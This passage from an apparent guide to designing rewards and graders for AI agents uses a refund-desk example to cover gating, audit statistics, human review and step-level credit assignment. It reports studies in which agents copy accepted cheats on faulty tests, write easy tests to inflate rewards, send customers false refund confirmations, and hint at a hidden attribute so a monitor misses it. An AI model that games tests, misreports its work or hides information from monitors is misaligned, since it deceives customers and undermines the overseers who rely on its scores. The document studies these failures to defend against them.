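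In live teams running GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat. In a controlled experiment, Vaid put the cheats into the record himself. With one accepted cheat in view, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

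Agents seem to have treated the accepted label partly as permission to cheat. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why some copied it even after it was rejected.

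Warnings from honest teammates worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates don't show how often a support agent would copy a false refund message.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), each new agent in a chain received passing solutions from the one before. On hard tasks, cheats persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. According to Vaid, the study also found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model family that resists copying in one setting may not do so in another.

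The shop would create the same risk if it stored accepted tickets as examples for its agent. One false accept could put a reply with an invented reference number into that memory, and the agent might then copy that reply on thousands of tickets. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the shop, this means checking a refund against the payment record before storing the ticket. The shop should probably also keep rejected tickets out of the shared memory, although Vaid didn't test whether this stops cheats from spreading.

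## Choosing a source for each judgment and combining sources

An agent can get one part of a ticket right and another wrong. On the split-payment kettle order, it wrote a kind reply but left $15 unpaid. A grader asked only whether the agent "did well" must combine these into one verdict, often without seeing much of the evidence. The shop will get more accurate scores if it asks narrower questions and picks a grader for each.

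### Assigning each judgment

The designer starts by splitting "did well" into parts. Two parts belong apart if an agent could get one right and the other wrong, or if they depend on different records. Four questions then settle who should judge each part:

1. Can a program compute the answer? If so, an environment check should score it on every ticket.
2. Who can see the evidence? This rules out some graders however capable they are, such as an AI judge that reads only replies and has to decide whether a refund went through.
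3. What does a wrong verdict cost?
4. What does a label cost, in money or in reviewers' time?

The last two questions are best answered together. Suppose an hour of reviewing costs the shop $30, so a 12-minute check of the full record costs $6. If a missed error costs $40, a person should check the ticket whenever the cheaper grader has more than a 15% chance of being wrong, because 15% of $40 is $6. For a $400 error, the threshold is 1.5%. It should be even lower for scores used in training, because the agent may repeat a rewarded mistake on thousands of tickets.

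Simple comparisons cost much less than full reviews. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes to choose between two answers, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. In the project's own results, label quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set brought almost no gain, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

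For the support agent, the procedure leads to an assignment like this:

| Judgment | Can a program compute it? | Who can see the evidence? | Cost of an error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right amount reached the right payment method, and nothing else changed | Yes | Anyone with the payment records | High | Environment check on every ticket |
| The customer was entitled to the refund | Only in the simulated copy | Anyone with the photo, order and policy | High | AI judge, with people for uncertain or expensive cases |
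| The reply contains no false claims | Partly, such as amounts and reference numbers | Anyone with the reply and the records | High | Program for the numbers, AI judge for the rest |
| The reply is polite and clear | No | Anyone with the reply | Low | AI judge |
| The agent handled an unusual payment correctly | Partly | A payments specialist | High, but rare | Specialist |
| The customer's problem is solved | No | The customer, a week later | Medium | Follow-up question to a random sample |

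The shop should use the customer's answer to check the other graders and not as a reward.

### Adding scores or requiring one of them

To turn the separate scores into one reward, designers usually take a weighted sum, as in the kettle rubric. Suppose a correct refund earns two points, and a polite tone, an apology and an explanation of what happens next earn one each:

| Attempt | Refund | Tone | Apology | Explanation | Sum divided by 5 | Sum if a correct refund is required |
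|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, curt reply | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refund to the wrong card, charming reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the points for politeness outweigh the penalty for the wrong refund. If GRPO compared these two attempts, it would make the polite, incorrect one more likely and the curt, correct one less likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as criteria compensating for one another, and notes that a model can learn to exploit it by collecting easy points in place of a critical one.

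Giving the refund more weight helps only partly. If it were worth four points, the curt success would score 0.57 and the charming failure 0.43. But if the other seven attempts in a group were rude failures that scored zero, training would still reinforce the charming failure.

The alternative is to make the correct refund a required condition, often called a gate. The program multiplies the sum by 1 if the refund is correct and by 0 if it isn't. *CARE* (2026) applies the same multiplication to criteria that target known tricks, so one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, reports that an agent's reward rose while its answers got worse, until rewards for good behaviour were made to depend on a correct answer. It recommends such a gate over adjusting the weights further.

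A gate works only if the agent passes it reasonably often. The support agent succeeds on 80% of tickets, so most attempts would keep their points for tone and clarity. On a new kind of ticket with a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight would contain no successes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

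Gates also make false rejects more harmful. If three gates each used an AI judge that wrongly rejected 10% of good tickets, and the judges erred independently, 27% of good tickets would earn nothing. The shop should therefore reserve gates for serious conditions that it can check reliably. The payment check qualifies, but the AI judge's verdict on false claims does so only if its false reject rate turns out to be low.

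Designers can also soften the gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria that must all hold and scores each group as one item, so a half-right refund gets no partial credit. For image generators, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a one-sided veto, in which a detector cancels any positive reward when it finds a known trick, but avoiding the trick adds no reward. The kettle rubric, by contrast, gave 0.9 points for making no false claims, even to an agent that had refunded nothing.

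### Correcting a cheap judge with an audit sample

The shop also needs to know how well the agent is doing overall, but most of its verdicts come from an AI judge that may be too generous. Suppose a new version of the agent goes live and the judge passes 82% of the week's 10,000 tickets. Reviewers spend all of their 100 hours scoring a random 500 of those tickets from the full record, and they pass 76%. The judge passes 81% of the same 500, which is five points too high, so the shop subtracts five points from 82% and estimates an overall pass rate of 77%.

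Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The variance of the estimate, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give it in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, can be written as:

variance = p(1 − p) / n + (d − (p − θ)²) / m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, θ is the reviewers' pass rate, d is the share of tickets on which they disagree, n is the 10,000 tickets and m the 500. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

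| Estimate | Standard error | Human reviews needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human scores alone | 1.9 points | 500 |
| Corrected, with 15% disagreement | 1.8 points | About 590 |
| Corrected, with 7% disagreement | 1.2 points | About 1,220 |

A judge that disagrees with people on 15% of tickets adds very little, while one that disagrees on 7% more than doubles the value of the reviewers' week. If the judge disagrees on more than about 18%, the shop would get a more precise estimate by ignoring it. A tuned version of the method prevents this by giving the judge less weight as its disagreement with people rises. At 15% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.58, which lowers the standard error to 1.6 points.

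The formula also helps in choosing a judge. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), which applies the method to surveys, points out that the uncertainty from the human sample depends on the gap between the human and judge scores on each item. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of tickets and never wrongly fails one, the correction removes its five-point bias and leaves a standard error of about 1.0 point. A judge that wrongly passes 7.5% of tickets and wrongly fails another 7.5% looks unbiased on average, but its standard error after correction is 1.8 points.

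The older correction, which uses the false accept and false reject rates and divides by 1 − a − b, gives a less precise estimate from the same audit. With 15% disagreement, the judge must have passed tickets that reviewers failed in 10% of the whole sample, and failed tickets that reviewers passed in another 5%. That implies a false accept rate of 42% and a false reject rate of 7%. The older correction would give 78% with a standard error of 2.9 points, which is larger than the standard error from the human scores alone. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples.

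*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when an audit has very few human labels, and its software requires at least 15. Fifteen labels would hardly help the shop, because the standard error at 15% disagreement would be about ten percentage points. Larger audits can be practical in a live product. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapted the method to ranked results and tried it in a production A/B test.

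The audit corrects the average but not the individual verdicts, so it can't fix the rewards used in training. It also relies on the reviewers' judgments to correct the judge, so if the reviewers miss a failed refund too, the error stays in the estimate.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

To improve individual verdicts, the shop can let the judge decide the easy tickets and send the rest to a better judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) does this with a chain of models, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. The user picks a level of agreement with people, and the method guarantees it for the cases it decides. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the chain exceeded 80% while deciding almost 80% of the cases. The shop could send the cases the chain leaves undecided to its reviewers.

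Other studies divide the labeling of training data between people and AI. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns which comparisons to give to each. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for labels that the AI probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model is trained on those labels. A label is suspect if the trained reward model disagrees with it, because the label then conflicts with the pattern in the others. People relabel some of the suspect pairs, and the cycle repeats.

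On chatbot conversations, this raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%, with human labels for only 6% of pairs. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of pairs. Human labels for randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly. Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself, so the full method also repeats the human labels in the training data and leaves out doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, accuracy on the conversations rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% in five rounds, compared with 87.7% with them.

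*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where people's preferences differ. A small model predicted which of two answers each person would prefer, and three other models estimated where it was likely to be wrong. Using true labels for the 20% of comparisons chosen this way closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on true ones. Choosing comparisons by the small model's own uncertainty closed only 40% to 49%, which suggests that a model's uncertainty is a weaker guide to its errors than other models' estimates.

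These results probably overstate what the shop would gain. Xu and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets, Ding and colleagues used synthetic preferences, and neither studied agents' transcripts. The percentages of the gap also make the differences sound larger than they are. Ding and colleagues' method beat the best existing one by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in average prediction score.

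Routing also determines whose tickets people read. When Ding and colleagues doubled the priority of a chosen tenth of the population, that group received over a third of the labels, and predictions for everyone else got worse. If the shop sent only refund disputes to its reviewers, it might never learn that the agent misunderstands customers who write in a second language.

The shop can't simply use uncertain tickets for its audit, because judges and people disagree more often on hard cases. It also needs random tickets, since reviewing only uncertain ones would miss cases where the judge is confident but wrong. If reviewers spent half their week on uncertain tickets and audited 250 random ones, the standard error at 15% disagreement would grow from 1.8 to 2.5 points. That loss of precision seems acceptable if the other 250 reviews go to expensive mistakes.

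### AI help for human reviewers

An AI system can also help a human reviewer instead of replacing her. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. However, the models also invented bugs. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

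The main danger is that reviewers defer to the AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who gets an answer with a persuasive explanation might always accept it, in which case the review adds nothing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found signs of this on cases where the model had low confidence, which are the cases a team would send to people. When reviewers saw the model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the examples it had got wrong than they did without help. Showing two contrasting judgments, as in a debate, seemed to reduce the problem.

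*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 122 low-confidence items. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right, but did not significantly raise it on the 76 items the AI got wrong.

This kind of deference would also bias the audit. Suppose reviewers saw the judge's verdicts and adopted half of those they would otherwise have overturned. Disagreement would drop from 15% to 7.5%, the reviewers' pass rate would rise from 76% to 78.5%, and the corrected estimate would become 79.5% instead of 77%. The standard error would shrink from 1.8 to 1.3 points, so the shop would be more confident in a less accurate estimate. This is another reason for audit reviewers to score tickets before they see the judge's verdicts. For uncertain tickets, a critic could point to the failed gift card call and leave the verdict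 to the reviewer.

### How much human feedback agents will need

Some researchers expect most of this human work to become unnecessary. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents will learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action without seeing its effects. An agent trained that way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor, or heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant.

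Their best example is AlphaProof, a system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. The same argument applies on a smaller scale to the support desk. Reviewers might mark down an unusual way of settling complaints that leads fewer customers to write in again, and only that later outcome would show that it works.

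Silver and Sutton still give people an important role. They count a user's report that a cake tasted good as grounded, because it describes a consequence. They also propose that users state a goal and rate their satisfaction, while a neural network learns which measurements to reward. They think a small amount of human data could steer a lot of learning, and that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

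*the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, prompted a discussion about whether such corrections would be enough. One commenter expects developers to patch reward hacking in every case they test, but expects the patches to fail in more extreme cases. Another asks what happens if the agent's situation changes faster than people can edit the reward. The reply's author is fairly relaxed about current models, because trainers can penalise lying as readily as they reward correct answers, but worries about future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and about actions that nobody can undo.

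In their survey, Liu and colleagues consider human feedback closely tied to human values but impractical as the only source.

The two camps agree on more than it seems, since even Silver and Sutton's design puts users' satisfaction above the measurements. They disagree about whether a little human feedback can reveal a bad reward before it does serious harm. AlphaProof's success is little evidence either way, because a formal proof checker already defines a correct proof, whereas a support desk has no such definition of success. An agent that minimises refunds will refuse everyone, and one that maximises satisfaction may promise $40 that never arrives. The shop could take nearly all of its training rewards from payment records, but someone would still have to decide that refusing a refund for worn shoes counts as a success, even when the customer leaves angry.

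## Scoring the whole task or scoring each step

An outcome score rates a whole episode, while a step score rates one step within it. The payment check gives the shop a fairly reliable outcome score, but each ticket takes 20 steps, and the score doesn't show which of them helped or hurt the result. Working that out during training is called the credit assignment problem.

### What one score does to twenty steps

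Suppose the agent attempts the split-payment kettle ticket eight times in the simulated copy, and six attempts succeed. The version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation turns the scores into +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for each failure. Every step gets its attempt's number. In one failure, the gift card refund fails and the agent promises the full $40 anyway, as before. The policy lookup, photo check and card refund are correct, but they get −1.73 too. In one success, the agent looks up the same order four times, and each lookup gets +0.58.

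Some of this unfairness cancels out. If the agent reads the policy once in every attempt, that step gets +0.58 six times and −1.73 twice, which adds up to zero. The false promise occurs only in failures, so nothing offsets its penalty.

Useful steps take much longer to detect from outcomes when the agent rarely takes them. Suppose the agent confirms on only 20% of tickets that the refund went through, and it succeeds on 90% of those tickets and 77.5% of the rest. The shop would need about 335 attempts to detect the benefit from outcomes alone, using the same error settings as for comparing two versions of the agent. A grader that recognised the confirmation as useful could reward it the first time.

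The agent also learns nothing from outcome scores in the roughly 17% of groups where all eight attempts succeed, even if it verified the customer's identity in only some of them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, observes that outcome scores become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating step scores.

### Human labels for each step

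The historical case for scoring each step comes from mathematics. According to *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that training reward models with feedback on each reasoning step worked significantly better than training them with feedback on the final answer alone. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains solutions in which people marked each step as good, neutral or bad. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out that annotators could qualify by agreeing with just over 75% of the reference labels, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

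This evidence only partly applies to agents. A reader can judge a line of algebra from the lines above it, but a reviewer needs the payment record to judge a refund call. If the shop's reviewers spent 12 minutes on the full record of each ticket, they would have 36 seconds per step and could label 10,000 of the week's 200,000 steps.

Reviewers could also label only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a compromise in which the learner gets a label on every k-th step. With k = 5, reviewers would label steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 of each ticket. They would label a single bad step only a fifth of the time if it was equally likely to be anywhere. The shop would do better to have them label the refund calls and replies, because mistakes there cause the most damage and are hard to undo.

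Pisano and Navigli score steps without human labels by using planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacked blocks, where a program can compute the best next move from any position. They generated about a million scored steps. An impossible move scores 0, a move into a dead end 0.25, one that forces backtracking 0.5, a valid but inefficient one 0.75 and an optimal one 1. Adding these steps to existing training data improved step graders in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

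No program can compute the best next action on a support desk. The shop would also need a different scale, because the puzzle scale scores an impossible action lower than a dead end. At the shop, an impossible refund call just returns an error, while a refund to a stranger's card is a dead end that costs money.

### Estimating a step's value by continuing from it

Math-Shepherd (2024) scores each step of a solution by checking only final answers. According to Pisano and Navigli, a program cuts off the solution after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

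The shop could do the same from the point where the gift card call failed. Suppose the agent resolves 80% of tickets from there. The rate rises to 90% if it retries the call and falls to 0% if it sends the false promise. Using these rates directly as rewards would be risky, because an agent could collect 0.8 each time it repeated a harmless lookup.

A better score is the success rate after the step minus the rate before it. The retry then scores +0.10, the false promise −0.80 and a repeated lookup about zero. Over a whole ticket, these changes add up to the final result minus the initial success rate, so the agent gains nothing by adding steps. The difference between a step's value and the average value at that point is called the advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that an agent that maximizes the advantage also maximizes the original reward,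 whichever agent finishes the task after the scored step. They also prove that rewarding the step's value itself can lead to a worse agent.

These estimates take a lot of computation. Running eight continuations after each step of a 20-step ticket adds 1,520 steps, 76 times as many as the original attempt. The estimates are also rough, because with eight continuations the standard error of an 80% success rate is 14 percentage points. The shop therefore could not reliably detect the retry's 10-point benefit. It could reduce the computation by continuing from only a few important steps, many times each.

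The shop can restore its simulated copy before each continuation, but many agents work where nobody can undo an action. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid repeated attempts by comparing a model from before reinforcement learning with the version that came out of it:

step score = β × log(probability of the step in the trained model / probability in the original model)

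Here β is a constant from training. A step scores high if training made it more likely. Oh and colleagues prove that this score equals the advantage if training found the best possible agent under its objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The method requires no labels or extra attempts. In their tests, it was better than trained step graders at picking the best of eight attempts. However, they tested it only for judging agents' work, so its value as a training reward is unknown. If the original reward had a loophole, training would have made the steps that exploit it more likely, so those steps would score well.

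### An AI judge that reads the next observation

An AI judge can score steps without repeating the task. In Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, the judge sees an action and what came back, such as a tool's output, a change on the screen or the user's reply. It votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. For agents whose final result a program can check, the reward for a step is:

reward for step t = o + (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m

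Here o is the outcome score for the episode, and r₁ to rₘ are the m votes on the step. In a failed attempt with an outcome of 0, a sensible policy lookup with votes of +1, +1 and 0 would get 0.67 instead of the same score as every other step. Training compares each step with steps at the same position in the other attempts. That is simple, but step 12 may be a refund call in one attempt and a request for a photo in another.

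Wang and colleagues compared the combined reward with outcome scores alone in two settings. A four-billion-parameter model that used tools to solve competition mathematics problems scored 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.19 with outcome scores alone. An agent that operates a graphical interface scored 0.33 with the combined reward and 0.31 without it. The interface agent was tested on the tasks it was trained on, so its small gain may not extend to new ones. Running the judge also takes extra computation.

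The next observation can mislead the judge. After the false promise on the kettle ticket, the customer writes back to thank the agent. A judge that sees only the reply and her thanks would probably vote +1 every time, giving the false promise a reward of 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a neutral step in a successful attempt. The judge needs the payment record to score this step correctly, just as it does when scoring the whole ticket.

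### Signals from checks, replies and attention

Programs can check some steps more reliably than an AI judge. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check intermediate results, such as whether the evidence an agent cites appears in the source or whether an equation holds. Training uses only outcome scores for the first 50 updates, then combines them with the checks. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 60.18% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, compared with 57.73% with ordinary GRPO.

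With these checks, the agent can learn from a group even when all eight attempts succeed. The shop could use them to favour attempts in which the agent verified the customer's identity before the refund. But when all outcomes are equal, only the checks distinguish the attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation almost entirely cancels the weight given to them. Two successful attempts that skipped a minor check could then be penalised as strongly as two that failed to pay the customer. Leaving out the division would keep the penalty in proportion.

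The environment's ordinary replies also contain information about single steps. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use them in a method called EFCA. In ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, a reply such as "Nothing happens" counts as −1, and one beginning "You open" or "You pick up" counts as +1. A second signal is negative if the last few replies have all been failures or have included no progress. EFCA combines the two signals into a score C and multiplies the step's usual reward by this weight, within set limits:

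weight = 1 + λC

With λ = 0.4 and a coefficient of 1.5 for the latest reply, a productive step in a successful attempt would count 1.6 times as much as usual and an unproductive one 0.4 times. If failed attempts have a reward of zero, multiplying that reward leaves it at zero, so EFCA can't credit the good steps in those attempts.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EFCA completed 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.0% for HGPO, the method it builds on, and 77.9% for ordinary GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, EFCA succeeded 75.9% of the time, while another method, GraphGPO, succeeded 78.7% of the time. With a seven-billion-parameter model, EFCA scored 96.0% on ALFWorld and GraphGPO scored 95.3%. Huo and colleagues claim a four-point gain over HGPO with the larger model, but this is doubtful because they list identical HGPO results for both model sizes.

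Removing one signal at a time from EFCA also gave puzzling results. The smaller model scored 91.0% without the signal from recent replies and 91.4% without the signal from the latest reply. Both scores are slightly below the 92.0% it scored with no reweighting. Either the signals help only in combination, or some of the differences are due to chance.

*AttnSR* (2026) looks inside the model instead. When a language model writes text, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the transcript. AttnSR starts at the last step and traces these weights backwards to estimate which earlier steps the ending relied on. It then divides a small reward among them, on top of the outcome score:

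total for earlier steps = 0.25 × confidence × (outcome − running average outcome)

Confidence ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the attention weights are clearly larger for certain steps. If the running average is 0.8 and confidence is 1, a success spreads +0.05 over the earlier steps and a failure spreads −0.20.

The experiments used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second model to predict rewards during the task. AttnSR raised success on 274 ALFWorld tasks from 91.2% to 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 to 8. A control that gave later steps more of the reward reached 92.3%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. AttnSR brought no clear gain on WebShop, where attempts got longer. Each result comes from a single training run.

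Attention can show that a step influenced the ending, but not whether the influence was good. All the earlier steps in an attempt get rewards with the same sign. If the false promise relied heavily on the order record and the refund policy, the correct lookups that found them would receive much of the penalty. An adaptation of TARL, in which an AI judge scores each turn, solved 265 of the 274 ALFWorld tasks, only one fewer than AttnSR.

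### Retraining one turn with a text hint

A score can show that a step was bad without showing what the agent should have done instead. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used written hints that change the model's behaviour at one chosen turn. In its example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on. One error among hundreds of calls hardly changes the final reward, so outcome scores do little to discourage it.

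The method works as follows:

1. The developer finds the turn with the mistake and writes a short hint, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
2. The model processes that turn again with the hint in its context, which lowers the probability of the wrong tool and raises that of a valid one.
3. Training shifts the probabilities of the model without the hint towards those of the model with it, for that turn only.
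4. The usual reward for the whole attempt continues to apply.

For the kettle ticket, the hint before the final reply could be "Check that both refunds went through before you confirm them." The agent would learn to check without the hint. This works only if the hint improves the agent's action, since otherwise the agent would have nothing useful to learn from it. Cursor used hints for coding style and communication as well as tool calls, but hasn't published how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from them.

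Wang and colleagues tested a similar method on three simulated users who wanted different styles, such as homework answers without bold text or numbered lists. They counted the sessions until the model met each preference from the first message in three consecutive sessions. When the users shared one model, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with hints and scores together, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints alone were slow because few replies contained a usable correction. When each user had a separate model, hints and scores took 15.0 sessions, about the same as storing the preferences in memory. The study covers simple matters of style, so it provides little evidence of how well hints would stop false promises.

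### When outcome scores can be enough

Jia and colleagues challenge the idea that learning from outcome scores is fundamentally harder. They imagine a learner that sees complete episodes with only a total reward for each. The learner fits a model that gives every step a score, choosing the scores so that they add up to the observed totals. The error in the resulting estimate of an agent's performance is at most about:

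H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of episodes, |R| the number of reward models the learner considers, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new agent's behaviour, and is the largest factor by which the new agent is more likely than the old one to reach a given situation and take a given action there. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many episodes for the same bound.

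Earlier analyses often measured coverage over entire episodes, which makes the problem look hopeless. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to choose the right action at each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence. But if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the ratio for any single step is only two.

The result requires that the true step rewards be among the models the learner considers, and that the current situation contain everything from the past that matters for the future. The second condition is awkward for language models because, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, if the situation is the entire text so far, the last step contains the whole episode and the factor of a million comes back. The guarantee is more useful for an agent whose situation fits in a short record, such as a list of which refunds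 have gone through.

Their proof is therefore consistent with Lightman and colleagues' experiments. Step labels can help a particular training method even if outcome scores contain enough information in principle. Unlike the method in the proof, GRPO doesn't fit a separate score to each step, so its difficulties with long tasks may come from GRPO itself.

### How step scores reward the wrong thing

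Adding up step scores can reward activity over results. Suppose the shop gave 1 point for a resolved ticket and 0.1 for each step the judge approved. An attempt that resolved the ticket in 8 approved steps would earn 1.8, while a failed attempt with 19 approved steps and one rejected step would earn 1.9. Training on these totals would favour failed attempts with many approved steps over shorter successful ones.

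EFCA's signals carry a similar risk, because "You open" counts as progress whether or not the agent needed anything from the drawer. On the support desk, every successful lookup would count as progress too. The risk is limited because the signals multiply the outcome score, so activity in a failed attempt still earns nothing.

Designers can also limit the total that step scores contribute. In AttnSR, the earlier steps add or subtract at most 0.25 in total, so a failure can't outscore a success. Xu and colleagues also cap the total, but for each group they pick a random number from 0 to 1 to set the weight between the outcome and the checks. When the checks get more than half the weight, a failed attempt that passes every check scores higher than a successful one that passes none.

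Step scores can also hold an agent to the grader's preferred method. If the rubric requires the agent to ask for a photo, an agent that notices a photo in the customer's first message may lose points for not asking. A judge might also mark down an agent that issues the gift card refund first, although the order doesn't matter. Silver and Sutton raise this objection to scoring actions before seeing their effects.

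Using the same step rubric for training and testing would hide such errors. Chen and colleagues warn that training and testing may both rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. The shop can avoid this by leaving step scores out of its release test and checking only whether the ticket ended correctly and whether the agent broke any rules.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

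Step scores that look accurate can still encourage a trick that takes several steps. Suppose the agent writes "both refunds confirmed" in the shop's internal notes at step 12, and an AI judge relies on that note when it scores the final reply. Ordinary reinforcement learning carries the later reward back to step 12 and reinforces writing the note. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training each step without the rewards from later steps.

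MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training reinforces each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, not for rewards from later steps. The overseer decides whether to approve a step by predicting how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. A human overseer might approve of checking the photo because it will help with the refund decision, but see no merit in a note about refunds that the agent hasn't checked.

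Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash in two settings, each with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, so its reward rose while its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards but didn't carry the reward for the code back to the test-writing step, the model got a lower reward but wrote better code.

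In the other setting, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. It scored higher than it could have without that information, and the monitor didn't detect the hints. With MONA, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the model to hint at nationality instead of stating it, because the model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

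Approval of a step has to be based on a forecast of its results, not on the results themselves. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the model went back to writing coded summaries. This requirement rules out estimating a step's value by continuing the task from that point, as well as adding the final outcome to every step's score, as OpenClaw-RL does.

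MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't stop tricks that take only one step. An overseer who can't see the failed gift card refund may still approve the false promise. The researchers think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. They developed it for future agents whose plans people may not be able to evaluate.

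### Matching the method to the task

Scoring only the outcome works well when the agent can attempt a task many times, a program can check the final result, and the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The shop's ordinary refunds meet all three conditions.

Step checks are worth adding when the process itself matters, as in verifying a customer's identity before a refund, or when the agent almost never completes the task. Continuations would be a poor choice for a new ticket type with a 1% success rate, because all eight would usually fail even from a sound starting point. They become useful once the agent succeeds more often, provided the shop can reset the environment.

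An AI judge is the better choice for steps that no program can check, if it can see the evidence for each one. Hints work well for mistakes that recur at a recognisable point and that the model avoids when reminded. Environment replies and attention weights are easy to collect, but the results so far come mostly from small models in simulated environments. The shop should test both against plain outcome scores before relying on them.

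MONA makes most sense when an agent's early actions can influence the grader and people can judge a plan in advance. The agent can't edit the payment processor's records, so there is little reason to use MONA for the refund check. The agent can more easily influence an AI judge that reads its notes, but giving the judge the payment record instead of the notes is a simpler fix than MONA.

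## When people should step in while the agent works

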